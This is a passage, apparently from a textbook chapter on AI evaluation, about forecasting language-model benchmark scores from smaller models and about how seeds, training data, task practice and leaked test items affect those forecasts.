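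Easy questions make a propensity simpler to measure, but on most benchmarks it affects scores much less than ability does, so the researchers had to write their own. Pushing the models also made their tendencies stronger than they might otherwise be. Adding propensities should therefore improve forecasts less for an ordinary model on an ordinary benchmark. An evaluator can measure the gain by making the forecasts with and without them.

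## Predicting the benchmark scores of a model not yet trained

Before training a large language model, a developer has no results from which to estimate its capability profile. But the developer can train much smaller models in the same way, measure how their results improve with size, and extend the trend to the large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and reported the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

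### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. It used smaller models to fit a *scaling law*, here a curve relating loss to the computing power used in training (*compute*). None of these models had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

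The second prediction was about HumanEval, a set of problems that involve writing short Python functions. This time the smaller models had used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The report plots only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The report does not give the error of any prediction in points.

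OpenAI used its curve to predict the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. A correct forecast of the average logarithm therefore does not determine the average pass rate. GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score was 67.0%, and OpenAI's report contains no forecast of it.

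GPT-4 went against the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to use a bet's expected value to say whether it was worth taking. It first sees solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then a question in which the outcome and the expected value disagree. For example, someone with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $20 might have lost. The bet was worth taking because it gains $7 on average, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome will answer that it was not.

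GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which accuracy had fallen as models grew. Anyone extending that trend would have expected it to do badly. OpenAI does not report a registered prediction for the task and presents it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

For HumanEval, OpenAI went straight from compute to performance. A common alternative takes two steps. The developer first fits a curve from compute *C* to loss *L* on the small models:

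*L* = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*)

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The second curve goes from loss to accuracy on a *downstream task*, a benchmark or practical task as opposed to text prediction. It is often logistic:

accuracy = *g* + (*h* − *g*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *g* is the accuracy of guessing, *h* is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and *k* is the curve's steepness. To predict accuracy, the developer puts the new model's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

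Suppose a developer has trained four small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and wants to predict the benchmark score of a fifth with ten times more again. The losses fit *L* = 2 + *C*^(−0.097), where *C* is compute as a multiple of the smallest model's, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above 2. The benchmark's questions each have four options. The small models' scores fit a logistic function of loss with a ceiling of 100%, a steepness of 8 and a midpoint of 2.42. A curve with a ceiling of 70%, a steepness of 10 and a midpoint of 2.53 fits about equally well. The lower ceiling might be right if many of the questions had wrong answer keys or required facts missing from the training data.

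| Compute | Loss | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 2.80 | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 2.64 | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 (new model) | 2.41 | 64.1% | 59.6% |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.6 points on the small models, which is too little to detect with a thousand questions, but their predictions for the new model are 4.5 points apart. The predicted loss also has some error, and on the first curve an error of 0.02, less than 1%, changes the predicted score by 3 points.

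The second step also assumes that two models with the same loss will have the same accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies that found this roughly true of models that differ in size or amount of training data. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions. On one benchmark, small models could outperform larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a standard declining learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) did worse than models with the same loss trained at a constant rate.

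### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

To calculate accuracy on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator starts from the quantity that scaling laws predict well and then processes it in ways that weaken its link to compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation through on five families of existing models and twelve benchmarks:

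1. The model gives the correct answer some probability out of all the text that could come next. The loss on that question is the negative logarithm of this probability.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer, which scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

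Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with almost nothing for the others. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer has improved from 3.9 to 3.2, but the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the options has dropped from 67% to 44%, and the model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of the wrong options changes with scale.

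Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question followed compute within a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling in the second step, that fell to 40% of the questions, and picking a single answer weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong options. These figures are for individual questions, and a benchmark average is smoother because ups and downs on different questions partly cancel. The paper therefore explains why accuracy is harder to predict, but it doesn't show how many points a forecast of the whole score would miss by.

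Pass-or-fail scoring makes scores hard to predict even when the questions aren't multiple choice. In the earlier example, where a ten-symbol answer counts only if every symbol is right, models that get 40%, 50% and 60% of symbols right solve about 0.1, 1 and 6 questions in a thousand, respectively, which gives a forecaster almost nothing to fit a trend to.

### Sorting the questions by difficulty

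Averaging the loss over a benchmark's easy and hard questions creates another error. Suppose a model's loss on the correct answer is 0.1 for one question and 3 for another. Its probabilities of answering correctly are then 90% and 5%, an average of 48%. But the average loss is 1.55, which converts to a probability of 21%. The error is small only if the questions are about equally hard for the model.

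Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, therefore group the questions before fitting anything. They trained eight small models, the largest with 12 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), and used them to predict a model with 70 billion parameters and about 27 times the compute of the largest small one. Each small model tried every question 100 times, which gave each question a profile of eight pass rates. The researchers grouped questions with similar profiles and fitted a curve to each group:

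accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*) × e^(−*aC*^(−*b*) − *c*)

They dropped groups of questions on which accuracy hardly rose with compute or seemed likely to level off too low, and extended the curves for the rest. They then used a final curve to convert the score on these predictable questions into a score on the whole benchmark. They fitted this curve to the small models and to one outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, whose results were already available.

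The table shows each method's error, in points, on the eight benchmarks. The last column shows the error from guessing that the new model would score the same as Qwen2-72B, which is about the same size. This guess is not one of the paper's methods.

| Benchmark | Actual score | Two-step method | Grouping, without Qwen2-72B | Grouping, with Qwen2-72B | Copying Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
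| GSM8K | 88.55 | 9.39 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 48.02 | 6.95 | 3.99 | 0.79 | 5.06 |
| BBH | 81.69 | 2.33 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 80.66 | 5.81 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 68.00 | 5.52 | 1.59 | 2.42 | 3.60 |
| AGIEval | 58.20 | 1.41 | 4.98 | 1.64 | 5.96 |
| DROP | 76.82 | 5.37 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-pro | 57.28 | 5.55 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | | **5.29** | **2.65** | **1.55** | **2.62** |

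With Qwen2-72B as the outside model, the grouping method had an average error of 1.55 points and a maximum error of 2.68, so all eight predictions would have met a 3-point tolerance. Without Qwen2-72B, its average error was 2.65 points, no better than copying the score of a similar model. The two-step method's error was twice that of copying. Models of similar size and date often have similar scores, so a forecaster can achieve an average error of two or three points without any theory or curve. The grouping method with Qwen2-72B did improve on copying, mostly on MATH and AGIEval, where the predicted model and the similar one differed by 5 points or more.

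The errors were larger when the target differed more from the small models. The researchers also used groups based on ordinary models to predict a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The average error over seven benchmarks rose to 3.11 points and the largest to 8.11. The researchers excluded multiple-choice tasks that compare the probabilities of the options, because their formula assumes a simple link between the loss on the answer and the pass rate.

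### One curve from compute to accuracy

In December 2025, a team at Apple proposed something much simpler. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing counts as zero. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same form, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average. Their formula therefore predicts the score people normally quote.

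They fit only models that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores are too noisy. In the invented example, that leaves the third and fourth models, with 36.0% and 49.3%. After rescaling, −log *Q* is 1.92 for the third model and 1.13 for the fourth, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log *Q* by 0.59. Another tenfold increase brings it to 0.66, which corresponds to a score of 63.7%. This is close to the 64.1% from the two-step method. But a curve with two free constants can always fit two points, so the developer couldn't tell from the fit whether the formula was wrong.

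Krajewski and colleagues had many more data points. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to those below a compute limit, and predicted the scores of those above it, which had used up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. The error on LBPP, a programming benchmark, was only 1.5 percentage points, but scores on it were so low that this was 13% of the actual value.

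In a separate comparison on the same models, two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct curve. The researchers attribute the larger errors to first-step errors that grow in the second step, as a small error in loss did in the invented example. Xu and colleagues, using different models, also found that a direct curve predicted scores better than the two-step method that goes through loss. Their direct curve had an average error of 3.10 points and a worst error of 6.00.

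The Apple result covers a smaller increase in compute than the others. A developer planning a model with 6.7 times the compute of the last one could use it, but it provides little evidence about a 1,000-fold increase like OpenAI's. The paper also gives no uncertainty range for its predictions, so a developer would have to choose a tolerance based on past errors.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

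In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make forecasts instead of choosing a formula. Its training data were 9,504 curves of accuracy over time, taken from the training records of 144 public language models. NeuNeu uses a model's accuracy during the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample of text, to predict its accuracy over the remaining 80%. It therefore cannot make predictions for a model whose training has not started, though it could help a developer decide whether to stop a run that has just begun.

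Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss. The researchers gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have had to predict, but the curves did not use the run's own early scores. A version of NeuNeu that used only the early scores, without probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the advantage came from using those scores and from not being limited to one formula.

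Among the benchmarks for which the paper lists separate errors, the error was smallest on HellaSwag (0.5 points), which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and largest on BoolQ (5.3 points), a set of yes-or-no questions. NeuNeu also predicts ranges that should contain the true accuracy 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also tested directional predictions of which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy on a task. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves 63.7%. A forecaster that is off by only 2 points on average can still pick the wrong run almost one time in four, because many runs finish close together. For a developer choosing between two training recipes, the direction is harder to predict than the scores.

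### When there is no smooth trend

Lourie and colleagues wanted to know how common smooth trends are. They reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and called a task predictable if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

accuracy = *a* × e^(*c* × loss) + *b*

Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) qualified. On the other 28, as models improved at predicting text, accuracy fell, changed direction, jumped after a long flat stretch, scattered widely around a trend, or showed no trend.

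Forecasters will not necessarily miss on 61% of tasks, because the definition concerns the shape of the results, and some shapes that fail it are still usable. If accuracy stays at chance whatever the loss, predicting that the next model will also score 25% may work very well, at least until the score jumps. A direct curve like Apple's can start flat and then rise steeply, so it might also fit some of the tasks with a jump. But a good fit to the models already measured does not guarantee a good forecast, and the results for many published methods cover a dozen or fewer popular benchmarks. The study shows that a developer should plot the small models' results on the particular task before trusting any curve.

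Comparing the loss of models trained on different collections of text requires measuring it on the same text, and the choice of that text affects the comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, keeping the same task scores but measuring loss on different texts. When they measured loss on text from C4, both kinds of model followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on source code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, and models trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on source code.

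Trends on the same task also differed between studies. Ten of the 46 tasks appear in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose curves looked different there. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction in the first study, which offered fewer answer options, and rose smoothly in the second. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models were too similar in loss, but it did show one in the first, which covered a wider range of loss. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, improved in both studies, but the amount of noise was very different. All these comparisons use data from two projects, which may share problems the researchers could not see.

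A curve can also fail when the new model comes from another developer. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula based on compute and prompt length to versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, then tested it on five other existing models. For Llama-2-70B, which belongs to the same family, the errors on arithmetic, common sense and translation were 0.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points. For the four models from other families, the average error was 6.8 points. The largest error was for Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher on common sense than the formula predicted. The formula had to extrapolate below the range of compute it was fitted on, but different training data and methods may also have contributed.

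### Made in advance or reconstructed afterwards

Of these predictions, only OpenAI's were made before the result was known. For the others, researchers set aside models that they had already trained or that others had released, and worked out what a method would have predicted.

A reconstruction can be honest and still flatter the method. Suppose that a team tries ten versions of a method, and each has a 20% chance of an average error below 2 points just by luck. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 89%. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance is lower, but the team will still tend to publish the version that did best. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared ways of grouping questions by the final error on the same 70-billion-parameter model they were predicting. The published method averaged 1.55 points, while the alternatives averaged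 2.5 or more. They write that they kept the target's results out of the grouping itself. (Their appendix gives each question's profile nine entries, although there were only eight small models. This may be a slip.)

The best way to check a reconstructed method is to apply it unchanged to the next model. A developer would fix the benchmarks, the formula, the rule for discarding small models and the tolerance, then publish the predicted scores before testing the model.

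OpenAI did only part of this. Registering the predictions prevented it from adjusting the curve after seeing GPT-4's score, but outsiders saw the predictions only when OpenAI released the results, so they cannot tell whether it made other predictions that failed. Because OpenAI did not report its errors in points, they also cannot check whether "very accurate" meant within 3 points. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models and hoped others would do the same.

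### What an accurate extrapolation supports

An extrapolation requires only results from smaller models and the assumption that the next model will continue the pattern, whereas a prediction made by the hypothetico-deductive method starts from a claim about a capability.

Suppose two researchers disagree about why larger models do better on a science benchmark. One thinks they reason better, and the other thinks they have memorized more of the answers. (Memorization is a practical concern. OpenAI left the BIG-bench benchmark out of GPT-4's reported results after finding that parts of it had got into the training data.) Both researchers can fit the same curve to the scores of the same small models and predict that a new model will score 64%. If it does, the odds between their explanations stay the same under Bayes' theorem, because the result was equally likely under either one. A tolerance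 of half a point would make the prediction riskier, but it wouldn't help settle their disagreement.

Extrapolation tests the curve. OpenAI extended a power law for loss, with an added constant, across a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, and the prediction's success supports the weak scaling claim that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe. The prediction also let OpenAI check its engineering, since a final loss well above the curve could have indicated a fault in the training run.

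The formulas differ in how much they explain. Xu and colleagues derive theirs from stated premises: the average loss on correct answers follows a power law, each question has one correct answer, and accuracy rises linearly from the guessing rate as the probability of the correct answer increases. A failed prediction would count against at least one of these premises, but they describe only probabilities and scores, not how a model reaches its answers. Krajewski and colleagues write that they cannot yet explain why their curve has its shape. Hu and colleagues avoid assuming a shape.

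A developer who only wants to know whether a model will be worth its training cost may not need an explanation of its predicted score. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do could extrapolate two curves, one for the original science questions and one for new, equally difficult questions that no model can have seen. The gap between the curves should widen with compute if larger models mainly memorize more, and stay the same or narrow if they mainly reason better. The two explanations therefore make different directional predictions, and the curves fitted to small models can also give a point prediction of the gap for the next model.

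## Allowing for differences in training history

Suppose an agent trained with PPO passes more tests than an agent trained with Rainbow, another reinforcement learning algorithm. *The Animal-AI Environment* points out that PPO is not necessarily the better algorithm if the agents also had different curricula, since either difference could explain the result. Evaluators can then compare only the combinations of algorithm and curriculum.

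The paper shows how much the curriculum can matter by comparing two kinds of agent, both trained using PPO with the same settings. One kind practised on randomly varied 2×2 mazes. The other practised in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls, and never saw a maze during training. The researchers trained four agents of each kind and tested the best of each on four types of maze.

| Training | 2×2 maze | 3×3 maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
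|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |
| 2×2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |

Someone who knew only the algorithm and its settings could not have predicted an agent's score on the 2×2 maze to within 3 points, because 64% and 99% were both possible. On the circular maze, which was the least like the 2×2 mazes, a guess of 40% would have been within a point of both agents' scores. The effect of training history therefore depends on the test, and it is largest when one system has practised something close to the test and another has not.

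### Random seeds

Two language models can have the same training data, code and settings and still differ, because training involves random choices. The *random seed* is a number that fixes these choices, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. To measure its effect, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across the runs of each size. Only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

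The individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Kappa settled at about 0.5 between runs that differed only in their seed. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer on about five questions in eight. An evaluator can therefore use one run to predict another's average score much more reliably than to predict which questions it will get right.

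*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports larger differences between seeds. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy "varies greatly" across eight seeds, even when the order of the data is fixed. The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because the two-standard-deviation rule in *PolyPythias* finds runs that are unusual for their group. If all ten runs were widely scattered, the rule might not identify any of them as unusual.

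Further training adds its own randomness. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters by training it further. Most of the standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one result in mathematics had a standard deviation of 5.6 and one in coding had 6.9. These are rough estimates because there were only three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a test of 1,000 questions, then repeated one recipe with different seeds. The scores varied about twice as much as the paper's figure for sampling error, which was 3.4 points, and the paper acknowledges that it had been reporting differences too small for its test to resolve.

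Only the largest developers can measure how much the largest models vary between training seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) reports that it is common practice to measure seed variation only at the smallest scale, because pretraining is expensive. According to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the *PolyPythias* models appear to be the only public set with several seeds and several pretraining checkpoints, and the largest has 410 million parameters.

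A standard deviation can also mislead when the seed determines whether a model learns something at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. When practice questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

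Suppose half the copies had scored 0% and half 30%. A point-value prediction of 15%, the average, would have been wrong for every copy. A forecaster would do better to predict the two scores and the probability of each. In the experiment, the lower cluster disappeared when practice questions made up more than 20% of the mixture. It also disappeared at 10% when the model was three times as large.

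These clusters may explain some of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Developers usually train one model of each size, and if the smaller one happens to fall in the lower cluster and the larger one in the upper, the score jumps even though the probability of success has risen only gradually. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so pass-or-fail scoring was not the only cause. However, resetting two layers of a finished model only approximates retraining it from scratch, and the clusters on MMLU mostly reflect whether a model had learned the answer format.

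### Training data

The choice of data can matter more than the seed. *ReScraper* compares five 400-million-parameter models trained on web text prepared by the paper's own method with five trained on web text prepared by another method, UltraX. The first group averaged 0.154 on a combined benchmark score and the second 0.142, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.004 in each group. The averages therefore differed by about three standard deviations, and the worst model in the first group beat the best in the second.

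In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 *checkpoints*, or saved stages of training, to study what affects the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to the same curve, even when one used the Llama architecture and the other used Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, the length of text a model could process and the settings of the training algorithm also had little effect on the curve. Changing the training data moved it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, moved it slightly.

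In the two-step method for predicting benchmark scores, the step from loss to accuracy may therefore fail if the new model's training data differ from the small models' data. *LLMs on the Line* doesn't show how many points off the prediction would be, because it measures loss on correct answers, not accuracy.

Developers can also choose data with particular benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. It trains a fast classifier to recognize the top 10% of these documents and by default keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text. A model trained this way could do better on the benchmark than expected from its compute, without having seen the test questions.

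### Practice on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. The paper treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

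Because reports on models from late 2023 onwards begin to mention such practices, they divided 56 language models into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this formula:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the training compute, *c* is the point at which accuracy begins to rise, and *α* is how fast it rises. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so *θ* is the accuracy gap between them at equal compute. The gap was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

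The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the gaps by giving some of the older models extra training of this kind, which raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K compared with the same models without it. Further training for both groups then removed the difference.

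Another experiment helps separate the effect of practice from that of memorized questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, usually use a *cloze* evaluation, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The researchers rewrote these questions in the style of MMLU, with the options listed, and evaluated MMLU in the cloze style. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in points.

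| Benchmark | Cloze | Options listed | Options listed, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8–7.3 | 0.5 |

Memorizing the test items should have helped the newer models at least somewhat on the cloze versions too. The gap is large only when the options are listed, so practice at multiple choice explains it better.

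The evidence is less clear for mathematics. Training on 600,000 problems may teach an older model new mathematics as well as familiarize it with the task. Equal scores after training show that older models can catch up with newer ones, but not that they had the same ability beforehand. This matters when using a score to measure a capability, but less when forecasting the score, which depends on the training either way.

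Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in models trained to reason. Other researchers had fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning and reported scores averaging 27 points above the original model's. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models on the test task, the difference almost disappeared. But models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so unequal training on the task does not explain every improvement.

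### Leaked test items

A model may also have seen the test questions themselves. If it would pass 64% of unseen questions, but 10% of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 0.9 × 64% + 10%, or 67.6%. That 3.6-point increase is enough to put the score outside a 3-point tolerance, though practice can cause larger gaps.

Developers can look for leaks by comparing their training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. That makes about five million pairs, even though the training set is tiny compared with the text used to pretrain a language model.

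Searching only for identical text would take less work but miss many leaks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased test questions got past such searches and leaks came through other datasets derived from a benchmark. A test can also leak without any of its questions entering the training data. If a developer repeatedly scores versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best one, these choices gradually adapt the model to that test.

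### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend, as a remedy, giving all models the same task-specific training before testing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Giving models the same extra practice can also make their scores easier to predict. Before the practice, the older models' accuracy on MMLU began to rise above guessing when training compute reached about 10²² calculations. After 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation after the practice, up from 63% before. A developer could therefore see the trend in much smaller models, though it would be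 the trend for models that had this practice.

One drawback of giving models the same training is that someone has to choose the data. Wang and Heckel trained the same model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points. Using one collection equalizes the training, but the scores could still be far from those another reasonable collection would have produced.

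To avoid this, Wang and Heckel let the model practise on the benchmark itself. It first practises on one question with a known answer, then attempts each of the other questions repeatedly, and the training program rewards it for agreeing with its most common answer. Using a different first question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. Wang and Heckel also had models practise on half of the benchmark, and the models did almost as well on the other half. But if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, this procedure rewards the mistake.

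Giving every model the same further training may not prepare them equally. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applies the same further training to models saved at different stages of pretraining and reports that those pretrained for too long are harder to fine-tune. The evaluator also needs to be able to train each model, which rules out many commercial ones. And the evaluation measures the further-trained model, which nobody may ever use. If customers will use a model as released, they also get any benefit from its earlier practice at multiple choice.

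### Fitting each family separately

An evaluator can instead leave the models as they are and fit separate parameters for each *family* of models with similar training. The *θ* in the formula above is a simple example, since it gives all the newer models one shared advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further and fit a whole curve to each combination of training data and other settings:

*L*_test = *K* × (*L*_text − *E*_text)^*κ* + *E*_test

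Here *L*_text is the loss on general text and *L*_test is the loss on the correct answers. *E*_text and *E*_test are the lowest values of these losses that models trained on a given collection of data could reach, and *K* and *κ* set the curve's height and shape. Because each training collection has its own curve, the evaluator no longer has to assume that models with the same loss on general text will have the same loss on the correct answers.

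Each curve needs its own data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 200 to 800 checkpoints for each configuration. A developer can save these during training, but an outsider may have only three or four released models from a family, which is no more than the number of constants in the formula. A new family has no earlier models. Models with the same family name may also have been trained differently, because a developer can change the data from one release to the next. A curve fitted to the earlier releases would then mispredict the new one, just as scaling-law forecasts often mispredict models from other developers.

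### Widening the tolerance

The last remedy is to accept that the training history is unknown and allow for it in the tolerance. Suppose that an evaluator predicts that a new model will pass 64% of about 520 questions. The standard deviations are 2.1 points for the sampling of questions, 1.0 for the random seed and 6.0 for the rest of the training history. (These figures are invented.) If the three sources of error are independent, their squares add:

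√(2.1² + 1.0² + 6.0²) = 6.4 points

The 95% range extends 1.96 times this, or about 12.6 points, either side of the prediction, so the evaluator should expect a score between roughly 51% and 77%.

Testing the model on more questions would hardly narrow the range. Even with unlimited questions, it would be 11.9 points either side, because almost all the uncertainty comes from differences in training history. If the evaluator allowed a tolerance of 3 points, the prediction would succeed only about 36% of the time, even if 64% were the right average for models of this kind.

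Fitting each family separately would narrow the range. Suppose that most of the 6.0 points comes from differences between families, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and that differences within a family contribute only 2.4. An evaluator who predicts that a new model will do as well as the average of its family's earlier models, after adjusting for compute, has these 95% ranges:

| What the evaluator knows | 95% range |
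|---|---|
| Nothing about the family | ±12.6 points |
| The score of one earlier model in the family | ±9.3 points |
| The scores of four earlier models | ±7.3 points |
| The scores of very many earlier models | ±6.6 points |

The first few models help the most. (The table assumes that each model had its own random sample of questions, so the earlier scores contain sampling and seed errors too.)

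The evaluator can estimate the spread due to training history on a real benchmark from how much the scores of past models with similar compute varied. The gaps that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found suggest that this spread differs a lot between benchmarks. If only half of the models in a group have an advantage, the standard deviation from this alone is half the advantage, which is about 4 points for MMLU and almost 10 for GSM8K. The evaluator should also plot the past scores, because a standard deviation summarizes them poorly if they form two clusters.

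The cost of a wide tolerance is that a successful prediction gives the theory behind it less support.

### Why a contrast can survive

An evaluator who cannot predict a model's score may still be able to predict that the model will do worse on one set of tasks than on another, because comparing the two scores cancels out any effect of training that they share.

How much cancels out depends on how closely the effects on the two sets of tasks are correlated. Suppose that training history has a standard deviation of 6.0 points on each set of tasks. Its effect on the difference then has a standard deviation of

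6.0 × √(2(1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, this is 2.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 6.0, so subtracting has gained nothing. With no correlation it is 8.5, and the difference is harder to predict than either score.

The next table adds the sampling error of both sets of tasks and the effect of the seed. It uses the same invented figures and assumes that the seed's effects are equally correlated. The last two columns give the probability that the model does worse on the test tasks, as predicted, if the average drop is 5 or 20 points.

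| Correlation | 95% range for the size of the drop | Direction right, 5-point drop | Direction right, 20-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±7.9 points | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | ±13.3 points | 77% | 99.8% |
| 0 | ±17.8 points | 71% | 98.6% |

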